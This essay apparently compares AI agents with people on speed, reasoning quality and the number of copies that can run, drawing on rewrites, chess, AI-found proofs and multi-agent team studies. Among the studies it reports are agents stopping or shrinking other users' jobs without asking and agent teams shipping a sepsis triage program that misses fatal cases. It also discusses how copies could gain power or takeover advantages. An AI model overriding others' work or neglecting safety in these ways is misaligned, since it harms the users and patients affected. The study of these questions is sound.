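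GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent under conditions closer to normal work. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) says the rewrite produced 800,000 lines of Rust and that one this size wasn't affordable before agents. The rewrite took about 14.5 weeks, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). GitHub replaced the old code in 128 batches, with human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout.

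That is about nine times as long as the Bun project took, for a somewhat smaller program. Human review may explain part of the difference. One person reading all 800,000 lines at 400 lines an hour would need 2,000 hours, or about a working year. But GitHub also had to keep its product running and was translating from a different language, so comparing the two projects doesn't show how much time the review took.

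If a team without agents would have needed a year or two for the GitHub rewrite, the speedup would be about four to seven times. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast agent couldn't exceed that if between a seventh and a quarter of the original job couldn't be sped up.

Headlines credited the GitHub rewrite to one engineer and $120,000 worth of tokens. Jovanović (2026) questions that description in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. A team supported that engineer, and the comparison should include the team's hours too. Leaving out the people who checked the work can make a project look faster or cheaper than it was.

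### What a small lead is worth

Even a small speed advantage can benefit an agent. Sotala points out that a mind running 10% faster than an otherwise equal rival gains more than an extra month of thinking every year, enough to outcompete it. If both spend 30% of their time waiting, the lead shrinks to about 25 days a year, which is still considerable.

How much those days matter depends on the work. A novelist gains little by finishing 25 days early. But the second company to file for a patent may get nothing, and a software company that repairs a security hole a day after criminals find it may already have lost its customers' data. Small leads matter most when decisions are urgent, as in automated trading. They also matter when companies' AI agents compete, since a company whose agents are 10% faster than a competitor's has the same advantage.

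A lead could also grow. Sotala describes a "speed explosion", an idea that goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Digital researchers design a faster computer, move onto it, and then design the next one in less time. Suppose the first design takes two years and each new computer doubles the researchers' speed. The next designs then take one year, six months, three months and so on, so any number of designs would take less than four years in total.

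This calculation leaves out the time needed to build each computer. If each one takes six months to build, however fast the researchers think, ten generations take at least five years and twenty take at least ten. The researchers would still make progress quickly, but new machines would arrive at a steady pace instead of ever faster. Sotala lists building computers among the bottlenecks that could end the explosion.

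### Work that cannot be hurried

A company can shorten some waits by buying a faster disk, rewriting a slow compiler or letting an agent approve routine changes. It has much less influence over how fast living things grow, age or fall ill.

A mouse is pregnant for about three weeks. The standard test of whether a chemical causes cancer in rats lasts two years, because tumours take that long to appear. Doctors have to wait five years to find out how many patients are still alive five years after a treatment.

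Suppose researchers need a month to design a two-year rat study and another month to analyse the results. An infinitely fast agent would cut the project from 26 months to 24, making it about 8% faster.

Researchers can sometimes replace a slow experiment with a quicker substitute, such as a test on bacteria that divide every twenty minutes or a computer model that predicts which chemicals are dangerous. An agent could make such substitutes much better, but somebody has to check their predictions against slow experiments before anyone can rely on them. A laboratory with enough rats could test a thousand chemicals at once, but it would still have to wait two years for the results.

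## Measuring quality of thought

Speed can easily look like quality of thought. Suppose an agent and a structural engineer each have an hour to design a footbridge, and the agent's design needs a fifth less steel. The engineer then gets a month and four colleagues to produce a new design. If the new design is as light as the agent's, the agent was only faster or did more work in the hour. If it is still heavier, the agent thinks better about bridges than five engineers do in a month.

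The answer still depends on which people take the test and how many copies of the agent they compete against. The test measures quality most clearly when one copy competes against people who have all the time and help they can use.

### Chess and Go

Chess comes close to meeting those conditions. Both players see the whole board, the rules settle who has won, and a rating system puts everyone on one scale. The physicist Arpad Elo designed the system so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If a player's rating is D points above the opponent's, the player's expected share of the points is:

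E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo rating system, a win counts as one point and a draw as half. Equal players can expect half the points each. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect a share E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the points. If D is 800, the power of ten is 10^(−2), or 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 99%.

Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts a beginner's chess rating at around 1,000 and a strong club player's at 1,800, so the club player would take about 99 points from 100 games. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, while the best chess programs are above 3,600. Against a program rated 3,600, Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from 100 games. This is a rough estimate, because chess programs now play mostly against each other and their ratings may not be comparable with people's.

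Extra thinking time would help Carlsen, but if each doubling added 70 points, he would need about ten doublings to close the gap. That would turn two hours of thought into about 100 days without sleep. The gains would probably shrink well before then, because a player who misjudges a position may not correct the mistake even with more time.

Working with colleagues doesn't automatically make up for weaker judgement, even against a single human. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated chess player, played an online game against more than 50,000 people. They had a day to discuss and vote on each move, and several strong young players advised them. Kasparov won in 62 moves. A vote is a crude way to combine opinions, so a better method might have helped the group more.

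Another way to isolate quality is to give a chess engine less computing power. IBM's Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate, so most of its strength came from judging positions better. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind removed the search altogether. Their neural network rated each legal move once and played the one it rated highest, yet it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Lichess ratings run higher than official ones, but this is still about grandmaster strength.

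Engines can also start with a handicap. In 2016 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played four games against the engine Komodo, each with a head start such as an extra pawn. Komodo won one and drew three. In 2020 Komodo played six games without a knight against the grandmaster David Smerdon, who won the match 5–1. A knight is worth about three pawns, so Komodo's better play could make up for a small disadvantage but not a large one. Part of that limit came from Komodo's training. Versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, that were trained specifically to play without a knight have since beaten grandmasters in fast games.

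In Go, the gap between humans and AI opened very quickly. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. A year later AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0, according to a 2018 article quoted by Mind Matters (2021). The best human play was evidently far below the best possible.

A program with a high rating can still be worse than people in some positions. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a top Go program in 14 games out of 15 with a trick that researchers had found by training a second program to look for weaknesses. Pelrine slowly surrounded a large ring of the program's stones while distracting it elsewhere, and the program failed to detect a danger that most club players would have noticed. Such a weakness has little effect on a rating, which averages results against the program's usual opponents, few of whom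 play this way.

People can learn some of the concepts that the programs use. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, for concepts that seemed to go beyond human chess knowledge. They then used positions illustrating each concept to teach four top grandmasters, all of whom got better at solving such positions. Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from practice with this kind of puzzle. Solving a puzzle built around an idea is also much easier than spotting the idea during a game. Still, the result suggests that part of AlphaZero's advantage was knowledge that people lacked but could learn.

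### New mathematics

People have had decades or centuries to solve the most famous problems in mathematics, and anyone could work on them. AI systems solved several of these problems in autumn 2026. The proofs give some idea of how much of the systems' success came from new ideas, and how much from persistence and breadth (knowing many fields at once).

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it implies that the number of primes up to n is very close to the number expected if each number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. The error is at most about √n, multiplied by a slowly growing factor. For example, there are 50,847,534 primes below a billion, and the estimate is off by about 1,700.

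On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a more general version, written in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the organisations responsible for Lean announced the next day that the proof had passed their checks. Yates, a mathematician, compares it to "Move 37", a move in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol that hardly any expert would have considered.

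Most of the tools in the proof already existed. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, lists theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another, and several other parts of modern number theory. The proof is unusual in chaining together about √x theta lifts, or about 1,000 for numbers around a million. Alpöge chose the general direction and Claude suggested the length of the chain, so the proof doesn't show what either could have done alone.

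The proof's length is a poor measure of its depth. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, cut the proof to about 76,000 lines within five days. More than 99% of the original was therefore unnecessary. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still took 13 steps for granted. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas, so any judgment of their originality is provisional.

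Experts have had longer to study a weaker result, the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which OpenAI's AI proved in October. They had expected a proof to need new concepts, but it didn't, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The number theorist Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Broad knowledge may have helped, but knowing the techniques wasn't enough to find the proof. Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered some of them and had not found this way of combining them.

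The human record on the Riemann hypothesis is harder to interpret because, for most of the 167 years mathematicians had, they lacked the tools the proof relies on. A fairer comparison is with someone who has today's tools and plenty of time. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil released a draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, which Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, describes as entirely human work. EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026) reports that the proof took Masullo 12 years. If the proof is correct, one person with enough time could reach the same result, and the AI's advantage on this problem was mainly speed. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the 940-page manuscript is, by Masullo's own account,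 far from ready and has several problems.

The Unique Games Conjecture is a better example of a new idea. It can be explained with a timetable in which every rule links two classes, so that the slot of one determines the slot of the other. For example, if history is in slot 3, physics must be in slot 5. The conjecture is that, with enough slots, satisfying even 1% of the rules can be NP-hard when some timetable satisfies 99% of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

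The usual approach to such a proof needs a code, which is a way of writing out an answer at greater length so that a checker can test it by reading only a few places. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, calls the code in OpenAI's proof, released in October, completely new and "some alien craziness". She makes these comments in messages that her husband quotes in Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, though she found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help.

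Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, also rates this device as new, and notes that the proof combines it with an existing theorem, used unchanged. Xie looked for new ideas in 38 of the 372 groups of results that OpenAI released in October. Many of the proofs apply an established method in a field where nobody seems to have tried it. Xie also found new devices, but no new theory on the scale of those that have reshaped whole areas of mathematics. These grades are provisional because they come from AI readings of the proofs and an incomplete search of earlier work.

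People may not have been far behind AI on the unique games conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result after hearing rumours of the AI proof. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code. Given a few more years, people might have settled the conjecture another way.

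The shortest of these proofs, at five pages, is on the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, every point moves except those on its axis, so the rotation leaves the axis unchanged. The problem is whether every transformation of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, leaves some smaller part of the space unchanged in this sense. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing a transformation that leaves no such part unchanged.

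Good mathematicians had been trying to prove the opposite. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013 that the answer was yes, then withdrew it after a gap came to light within days. Per Enflo, who had helped to settle the problem for a more general class of spaces, claimed in 2023 to have proved the same answer. More time and more colleagues don't help mathematicians much if they are trying to prove something false.

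Claude had a head start, because on 5 November, while working on the problem, it read a construction from OpenAI's October result on a related but easier question. Nine days later it had the proof. OpenAI's construction keeps the building blocks of the transformation separate, whereas Claude's construction links copies of the same block through small disturbances. This is a real new step, but it builds on another AI system's work, and we can't tell from the five finished pages how many attempts failed first.

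The search can involve many copies of a model. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes how many instances of an Anthropic model produced a proof about the limits of quantum computers. Some searched for existing ideas, others proposed new ones or combined and tested them, and others supervised. Because the instances divided the work, much as a research group does, part of the proof's apparent quality should be attributed to modularity.

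These results make it hard to deny that AI systems can match or exceed the best mathematicians at proving clearly stated theorems. They are weaker evidence of ability in the rest of mathematics, because people posed all three problems, and deciding which questions are worth asking is a large part of a mathematician's skill. A list of solved problems also doesn't show how many others the systems tried and failed to solve.

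### Forecasting and persuasion

AI systems are not clearly ahead of the best people at forecasting. The forecasting site Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that the professionals led by 20 points.

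The tie could mean that the bots have caught up and will soon pull ahead, or that both teams are close to the best possible score. If the bots still had plenty of room to improve, one might have expected them to take a clear lead between spring and summer. But a few months is a short time, and forecasting scores are so noisy that a modest lead could easily go unnoticed.

Results on persuasion are mixed and depend on how the AI system tries to persuade. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did. In a test with real donations, it was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers.

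Debate champions and canvassers are strong human baselines, but a chatbot's advantage over them may come partly from speed. A chatbot can produce a detailed reply with six relevant facts in a few seconds, while a debater has to remember them. To measure quality alone, researchers could give the debater an hour and a research assistant for each reply and see whether the chatbot still wins.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against the user's view whenever an economic policy came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

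The difference shows that an agent's persuasiveness depends on how it is used. A campaign that relied on a model's casual remarks would persuade voters much less than one that could get them to sit down and argue with the same model. The difference doesn't show that people resist hidden persuasion better, because the covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, which may have been rarely, whereas the open conversation was entirely about that subject.

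### How much better than people is possible?

An agent can be far better than the best people only where the best people are far from the limit of possible performance. That gap varies by field. Noughts and crosses is an extreme case, where a sensible child already plays perfectly and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child.

AI has improved most in fields where answers can be checked quickly. A program can tell immediately whether a chess game is over or a Lean proof is correct, so a model can make millions of attempts in training and learn from each one. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, as saying that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". A forecast can also be tested, but the result may take months to arrive. People may never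 agree on whether a novel is good or a merger was wise, which makes it harder to train an agent on such tasks or to show that it is superhuman at them.

Noise puts a limit on forecasting in particular. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone could know in advance. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If p is the true probability and q is the forecast, the average score is:

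p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster says 70% and gets an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A slightly worse forecaster says 60% and averages 0.22. Better thinking can remove the extra 0.01, but the remaining 0.21, about 95% of the worse forecaster's score, is due to chance. It would take about 340 questions like this one to be reasonably sure which forecaster was better.

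Missing information also limits what thinking can do. If only a biopsy can show whether a lump is cancerous, even the cleverest doctor has to order one. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted in Mind Matters, calls games "a very, very unusual thing", partly because chess and Go players can see every piece. But thinking well is still an advantage when information is hidden. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus beat elite professionals without seeing their cards. It won about five big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) per hundred hands, a strong result in poker, though it took thousands of hands to establish.

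Mathematicians can prove limits on how well some problems can be solved quickly. Suppose you want to divide the people in a network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. A known method quickly finds a division with at least 87.8% of the largest possible number. The Unique Games proof implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. This means no agent will ever have a fast method that guarantees more, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check can also be solved quickly, which most experts doubt. An agent could still do better on most networks that come up in practice.

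Another limit applies to multiplying two square tables of numbers, which AI models do constantly. For tables with n rows, the school method takes about n³ steps. According to Aaronson (2026), *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, OpenAI's AI found a method that takes about n^(9/4) steps and proved that no method can achieve a smaller power of n. For tables with 10,000 rows, that is about a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors. This thousandfold saving is large, but even a perfect thinker would gain almost nothing more as the tables grew.

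Such limits matter for comparing agents with people only if people are already close to them, and nobody has shown that people are close in drug design, military planning or most other work. An agent could fail to cure ageing and still outthink every expert, since a superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues stress, would not be omnipotent.

### Long-range strategy

The argument about power depends heavily on whether better thinking helps in long-range strategy. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that it helps less than the comparison with chess suggests, because the real world is so unpredictable that the benefits of better calculation shrink as plans get longer. They expect AI to be far better than people at tasks with short horizons, such as writing code. But human leaders could use such systems as tools, so an AI system with its own long-term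 goals would have little advantage over those leaders.

Weather forecasting shows how unpredictability could limit the advantage of better understanding. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every two days. Halving the initial error then keeps the forecast useful for two more days, and making the error a thousand times smaller adds only about 20 days. If politics and business behave the same way, an agent that understands the present a thousand times better than a prime minister does still could not predict events years ahead.

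Some evidence suggests that intelligence isn't what separates the best leaders from the rest. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer compared the military test scores of Swedish men with their later careers. The typical chief executive of a large company had scored higher than about 83% of men, which is good but far from exceptional. This shows that companies don't choose their leaders mainly for intelligence. But we can infer little from it about how a much more intelligent leader would perform, because the scores cover only the range found among people.

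One reply to Barak and Edelman is that a strategist doesn't have to see far ahead. A chess engine can't calculate from the opening to the end of the game. It wins by repeatedly reaching slightly better positions and responding well to the opponent's moves. A company can keep cash in reserve and sign short leases without knowing what the next recession will look like. An agent that was better at keeping its options open and revising its plans could have an advantage over many years without long-range predictions.

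Small advantages can also add up. An agent that wins 51% of even bets has only about a 54% chance of being ahead after 100 of them, but about a 98% chance after 10,000. The bets have to be small and largely independent, because one huge loss could wipe out thousands of small gains. A slight edge is therefore much more useful to an agent that trades shares or probes computer networks thousands of times a day than to a general whose war may depend on two or three decisions.

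Barak and Edelman's conclusion also depends on people having AI tools that they can trust and that are about as good as the rival system. A chess player who could consult an engine on every move would have little to fear from another engine. If the player's engine were much weaker, or sometimes gave bad advice on purpose, the player would probably lose.

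## Measuring modularity, the copying and recombining of agents

Modularity consists of four abilities: copying an agent, enlarging it, replacing its parts and combining it with specialists. With today's models, some of these are much easier to use than others.

### Copying, enlarging, replacing and combining

Copying an agent is the easiest operation. A trained model is a file of parameters, so an operator can start another copy by loading the file onto more chips or by opening another conversation on chips that already hold it. The operator can also copy the record of what an agent has read and done partway through a job. A law firm could have one agent spend an hour reading the documents in a case, then start twenty copies from that point, each knowing the case as well as the first.

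People take much longer to produce. Sotala cites an estimate that raising a child in the United States costs between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that an operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully formed copy of the newest edition, while people need nine months "to produce a drooling baby".

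The introductory site AISafety.info notes that an AI system could be the size of a warehouse, while a human head has to fit through the birth canal. Enlarging an agent takes months, though, because its owner has to train a larger model. Buying more chips doesn't make a finished model any cleverer. In an afternoon, an operator can only let the agent use more tokens for reasoning or keep more text in view, up to the limit the model was built for. Sotala suggests that extra computing power might work like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought at once.

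The parts of an agent outside its model are easy to replace, and so is the model as a whole. An operator can swap in a newer model overnight and keep the agent's tools and notes. Changing what is inside the model is harder. Developers can fine-tune it by training it further on examples such as insurance claims, and they often store the changes in a small add-on file that they can attach or remove. But they can't take a model's knowledge of French law out and put it into another model, because nobody knows exactly which of its billions of parameters hold that knowledge.

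Sotala discusses a more ambitious kind of part, a "codic cortex" that would perceive computer code as directly as the brain's visual cortex perceives objects. Developers today take a simpler approach and give a general model access to a specialist program. 张 (2026) describes one example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, in *挑战厄多斯难题，批量解决44个开放数学猜想，“深度思维”用AI探索科研级别数学问题*. Its fullest version coordinates several sub-agents (agents directed by another agent or program) and can use AlphaProof, a program specialized in formal proofs. The system attempted 353 open problems named after the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, two of which had been open for more than 50 years.

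The most basic version of AlphaProof Nexus, which relies mainly on a commercial language model and the Lean proof checker, solved the same nine problems but needed more computing power for the harder ones. The specialist and the sub-agents therefore saved computing power but weren't essential to finding these proofs.

Copying matters most for the argument about power. To measure it, we need to know how many copies an owner can run and how much more a group achieves than a single copy.

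### How many copies an owner can run

AISafety.info points out that the computers used to train a model can then run huge numbers of copies of it, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of how many.

Let P be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. By the rule of thumb from the speed comparison, writing one token takes about 2P operations. Training on one token takes about 6P operations, of which 2P go on processing the token and 4P on working out how to adjust the parameters. Training on all the data therefore takes about 6PD. If the same computers then run the model for as long as they spent training it, the number of tokens they can write is:

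6PD / 2P = 3D

The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model takes more computing to run but also took more to train.

Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, its computers could generate 45 trillion tokens, or about 5.2 million a second. At 50 tokens a second per copy, that is enough to run about 100,000 copies. Together they would produce words as fast as 1.6 million people talking at once, and would generate as many tokens as the Bun rewrite's 690 million in just over two minutes.

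The true number could be much lower. Chips are less efficient when a model is writing than when it is being trained. In training, they use each parameter on thousands of tokens at a time, but in writing they must fetch the parameters from memory again for every new token. Serving many conversations together recovers only part of the lost efficiency. Agents also read far more than they write, and reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one. If an agent reads nine new tokens for every one it writes, the same computers can support only about 10,000 copies.

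Other omissions make the estimate too low. 6PD covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Genewein and colleagues note that the later stages, which often consist of practice on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as the first, or more. If they double the total and the company still finishes training in 100 days, it must have twice as many computers, which can then run 200,000 copies. Agents also spend time waiting for tests to run and web pages to load, and other copies can use the chips in the meantime.

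The number of copies that a fixed budget can run also rises each year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the money that runs 100,000 copies today would run at least 1.6 million copies of the same model in two years. An owner might instead prefer fewer copies of a better model, and also needs some computers to train the next one.

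Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts the number of agents working at once in August 2026 at about 30,000. Sotala estimated in 2012 that a digital mind could make about 12,000 copies of itself by breaking into personal computers, if those computers became a hundred times as powerful. Today's best models need racks of specialised chips, so for now the owners of data centres largely decide how many copies exist.

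In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) counts an AI system as a digital mind if it has enough of five traits, including stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn. Shiller makes two estimates, one based on the likely demand for such systems and the other on the likely supply of chips. Together they suggest that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the true number could differ by several factors of ten. Shiller expects demand, rather than computing power, to limit the number, and expects most digital minds to be virtual friends, personal assistants and game characters.

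The number of digital minds is a poor measure of how much work they can do, because some may be active for only a small part of the day. A virtual friend, for example, might write for only 15 minutes a day. One copy running around the clock could do the writing for 96 such friends, so 300 million of them would need only about 3 million full-time copies.

### Paying to finish sooner

An owner with many copies of an agent can finish a job sooner by using more tokens. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, and an agent costs $5 an hour. One hour of the job, for planning and final assembly, can't be divided, but the other nine can. If ten agents share those nine hours, they also have to brief each other and read each other's messages. If this doubles the shared work to 18 hours, the team finishes in 1 + 18/10 = 2.8 hours and costs $95 instead of $50.

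A hundred agents have more to coordinate. If the shared part now takes five times as much work, or 45 hours, they finish in 1 + 45/100 = 1.45 hours and cost $230.

| Agents | Hours to finish | Total cost | Extra cost per hour saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $50 | |
| 10 | 2.8 | $95 | $6 |
| 100 | 1.45 | $230 | $100 |

A shop whose website crashes on the busiest day of the year would gladly pay $100 for extra agents to restore it an hour sooner, but someone who only needs a report by Monday would use one agent.

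Coordination gets harder as a team grows, because the number of pairs who might need to talk grows much faster than the team. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Human organisations deal with this by adding layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI organisations might need fewer layers, because an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee.

The doubling and the factor of five are invented, but they are within the range that *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports for real teams. The overhead relative to a single agent was 58% for agents that worked separately and 515% for teams with both a manager and direct messages between members.

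### Work that divides and work that doesn't

Kim and colleagues mainly wanted to know when a team does better than a single agent. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: separate agents whose answers a program joined together, a manager with workers, a group in which everyone could talk to everyone, and a mixture of the last two. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps, so a team couldn't do better just by doing more work.

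The table gives the scores of the worst and best kinds of team, relative to a single agent, on five of the six tasks.

| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

On the sixth task, which involved typing commands into a computer, separate agents did 2% better than a single agent, while a team with a manager did 19% worse.

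Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news while another reads company filings, and neither has to wait for the other. The Minecraft tasks are mostly short chains of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. In a team with a manager, one agent was assigned to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took no time to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent, which crafted the wall, did useful work, and the others used up part of the shared budget.

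Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. There was less room for improvement, but the overhead of coordination stayed the same.

The paper's figures for error growth are estimates, drawn from the agents' logs, of the extra work that errors caused. Growth was 17-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their answers, and about fourfold under a manager. These figures are easy to misread as increases in the failure rate, but teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

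The results probably understate what copies can do for an owner today. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better. The fixed budget is right for testing whether dividing the work helps in itself, but an owner with 100,000 copies usually adds agents to do more work in total. With a hundred times the budget of one agent, a team can waste half its effort and still achieve far more.

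### Copies that share a goal

Groups of people have another problem that copies might avoid. In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups of rational, selfish people find it hard to achieve even goals they all share. Suppose a thousand fishermen use a harbour that needs dredging, and every $100 they spend on it brings $1,000 in benefits, shared equally. A fisherman who pays $100 gets back $1. Each is better off letting the others pay, so the harbour silts up, even though the group would have gained $900 from every $100 spent.

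If a thousand copies shared the single goal of making the whole fleet richer, each would pay the $100 cost because the $1,000 benefit is larger. Sotala calls this "perfect co-operation". The copies would need no contracts, bonuses or inspectors to stop them cheating each other, and a copy might even accept its own deletion as long as the others carried on. Companies and governments spend a great deal on preventing their own members from cheating, so the savings could be large.

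The argument depends on the copies having the same goal, and coming from the same model doesn't guarantee that. Today's agents get most of their specific goals from their instructions. If one copy represents the buyer of a house and another the seller, they have opposite goals for the price.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested agents in this position in *Worse Together*. In one of their four settings, four to sixteen researchers each had their own agent, and the agents shared an overnight token budget too small for everybody's jobs. For comparison, a single coordinator agent served all the researchers. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, the team of separate agents achieved 30%, and teams that couldn't exchange messages achieved 7%.

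In larger teams, a smaller share of the agents did anything. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not be the only reason. A likelier explanation than free-riding is that no agent decided which work mattered most. A selfish agent would presumably have pushed its own user's jobs to the front. When Paliskara and colleagues added a leader told to rank the jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

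The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher. Polite agents can therefore make a group less productive, at least when nobody is in charge.

In another setting, personal assistants placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. Another agent had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of the runs that agent hadn't read it before ordering. When Paliskara and colleagues blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they simply repeated the runs.

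More messages didn't always help either. In a simulated clinic, the agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar and rebook the people they displaced. Opus 5 teams that shared only the calendar and patients' notes succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 70% for teams that could also message each other. Clearer instructions, such as a rule against sending urgent patients elsewhere, raised the messaging teams' success rate to 95%. The coordinator had achieved 84% without those instructions. Some failures of teamwork are evidently easy to fix, and an owner who finds a fix can give it to every team at once.

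### When nobody feels responsible

A shared goal doesn't solve every problem in a team of copies. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared one agent with a team of nine copies, a manager and eight programmers, all working towards the same goals. They ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Both targets could not be met, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% and discharging the rest costs an average of $1,445. The agents had to choose between missing more cases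 and spending more money.

The teams usually missed more cases than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases their programs caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. But a model's gap can vary between tasks. On a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of three points, the smallest of any model.

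Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on patient data, and therefore less likely to notice that it would let people die. Even when an agent noticed, the team was less likely to fix the problem. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on safety, but only four points higher after adjusting for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and for the news recommender it held consistently for only one model.

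The most reliable way to close the gap was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Hospitals and airlines use much the same methods with people. Setting up a group chat or having the copies review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap.

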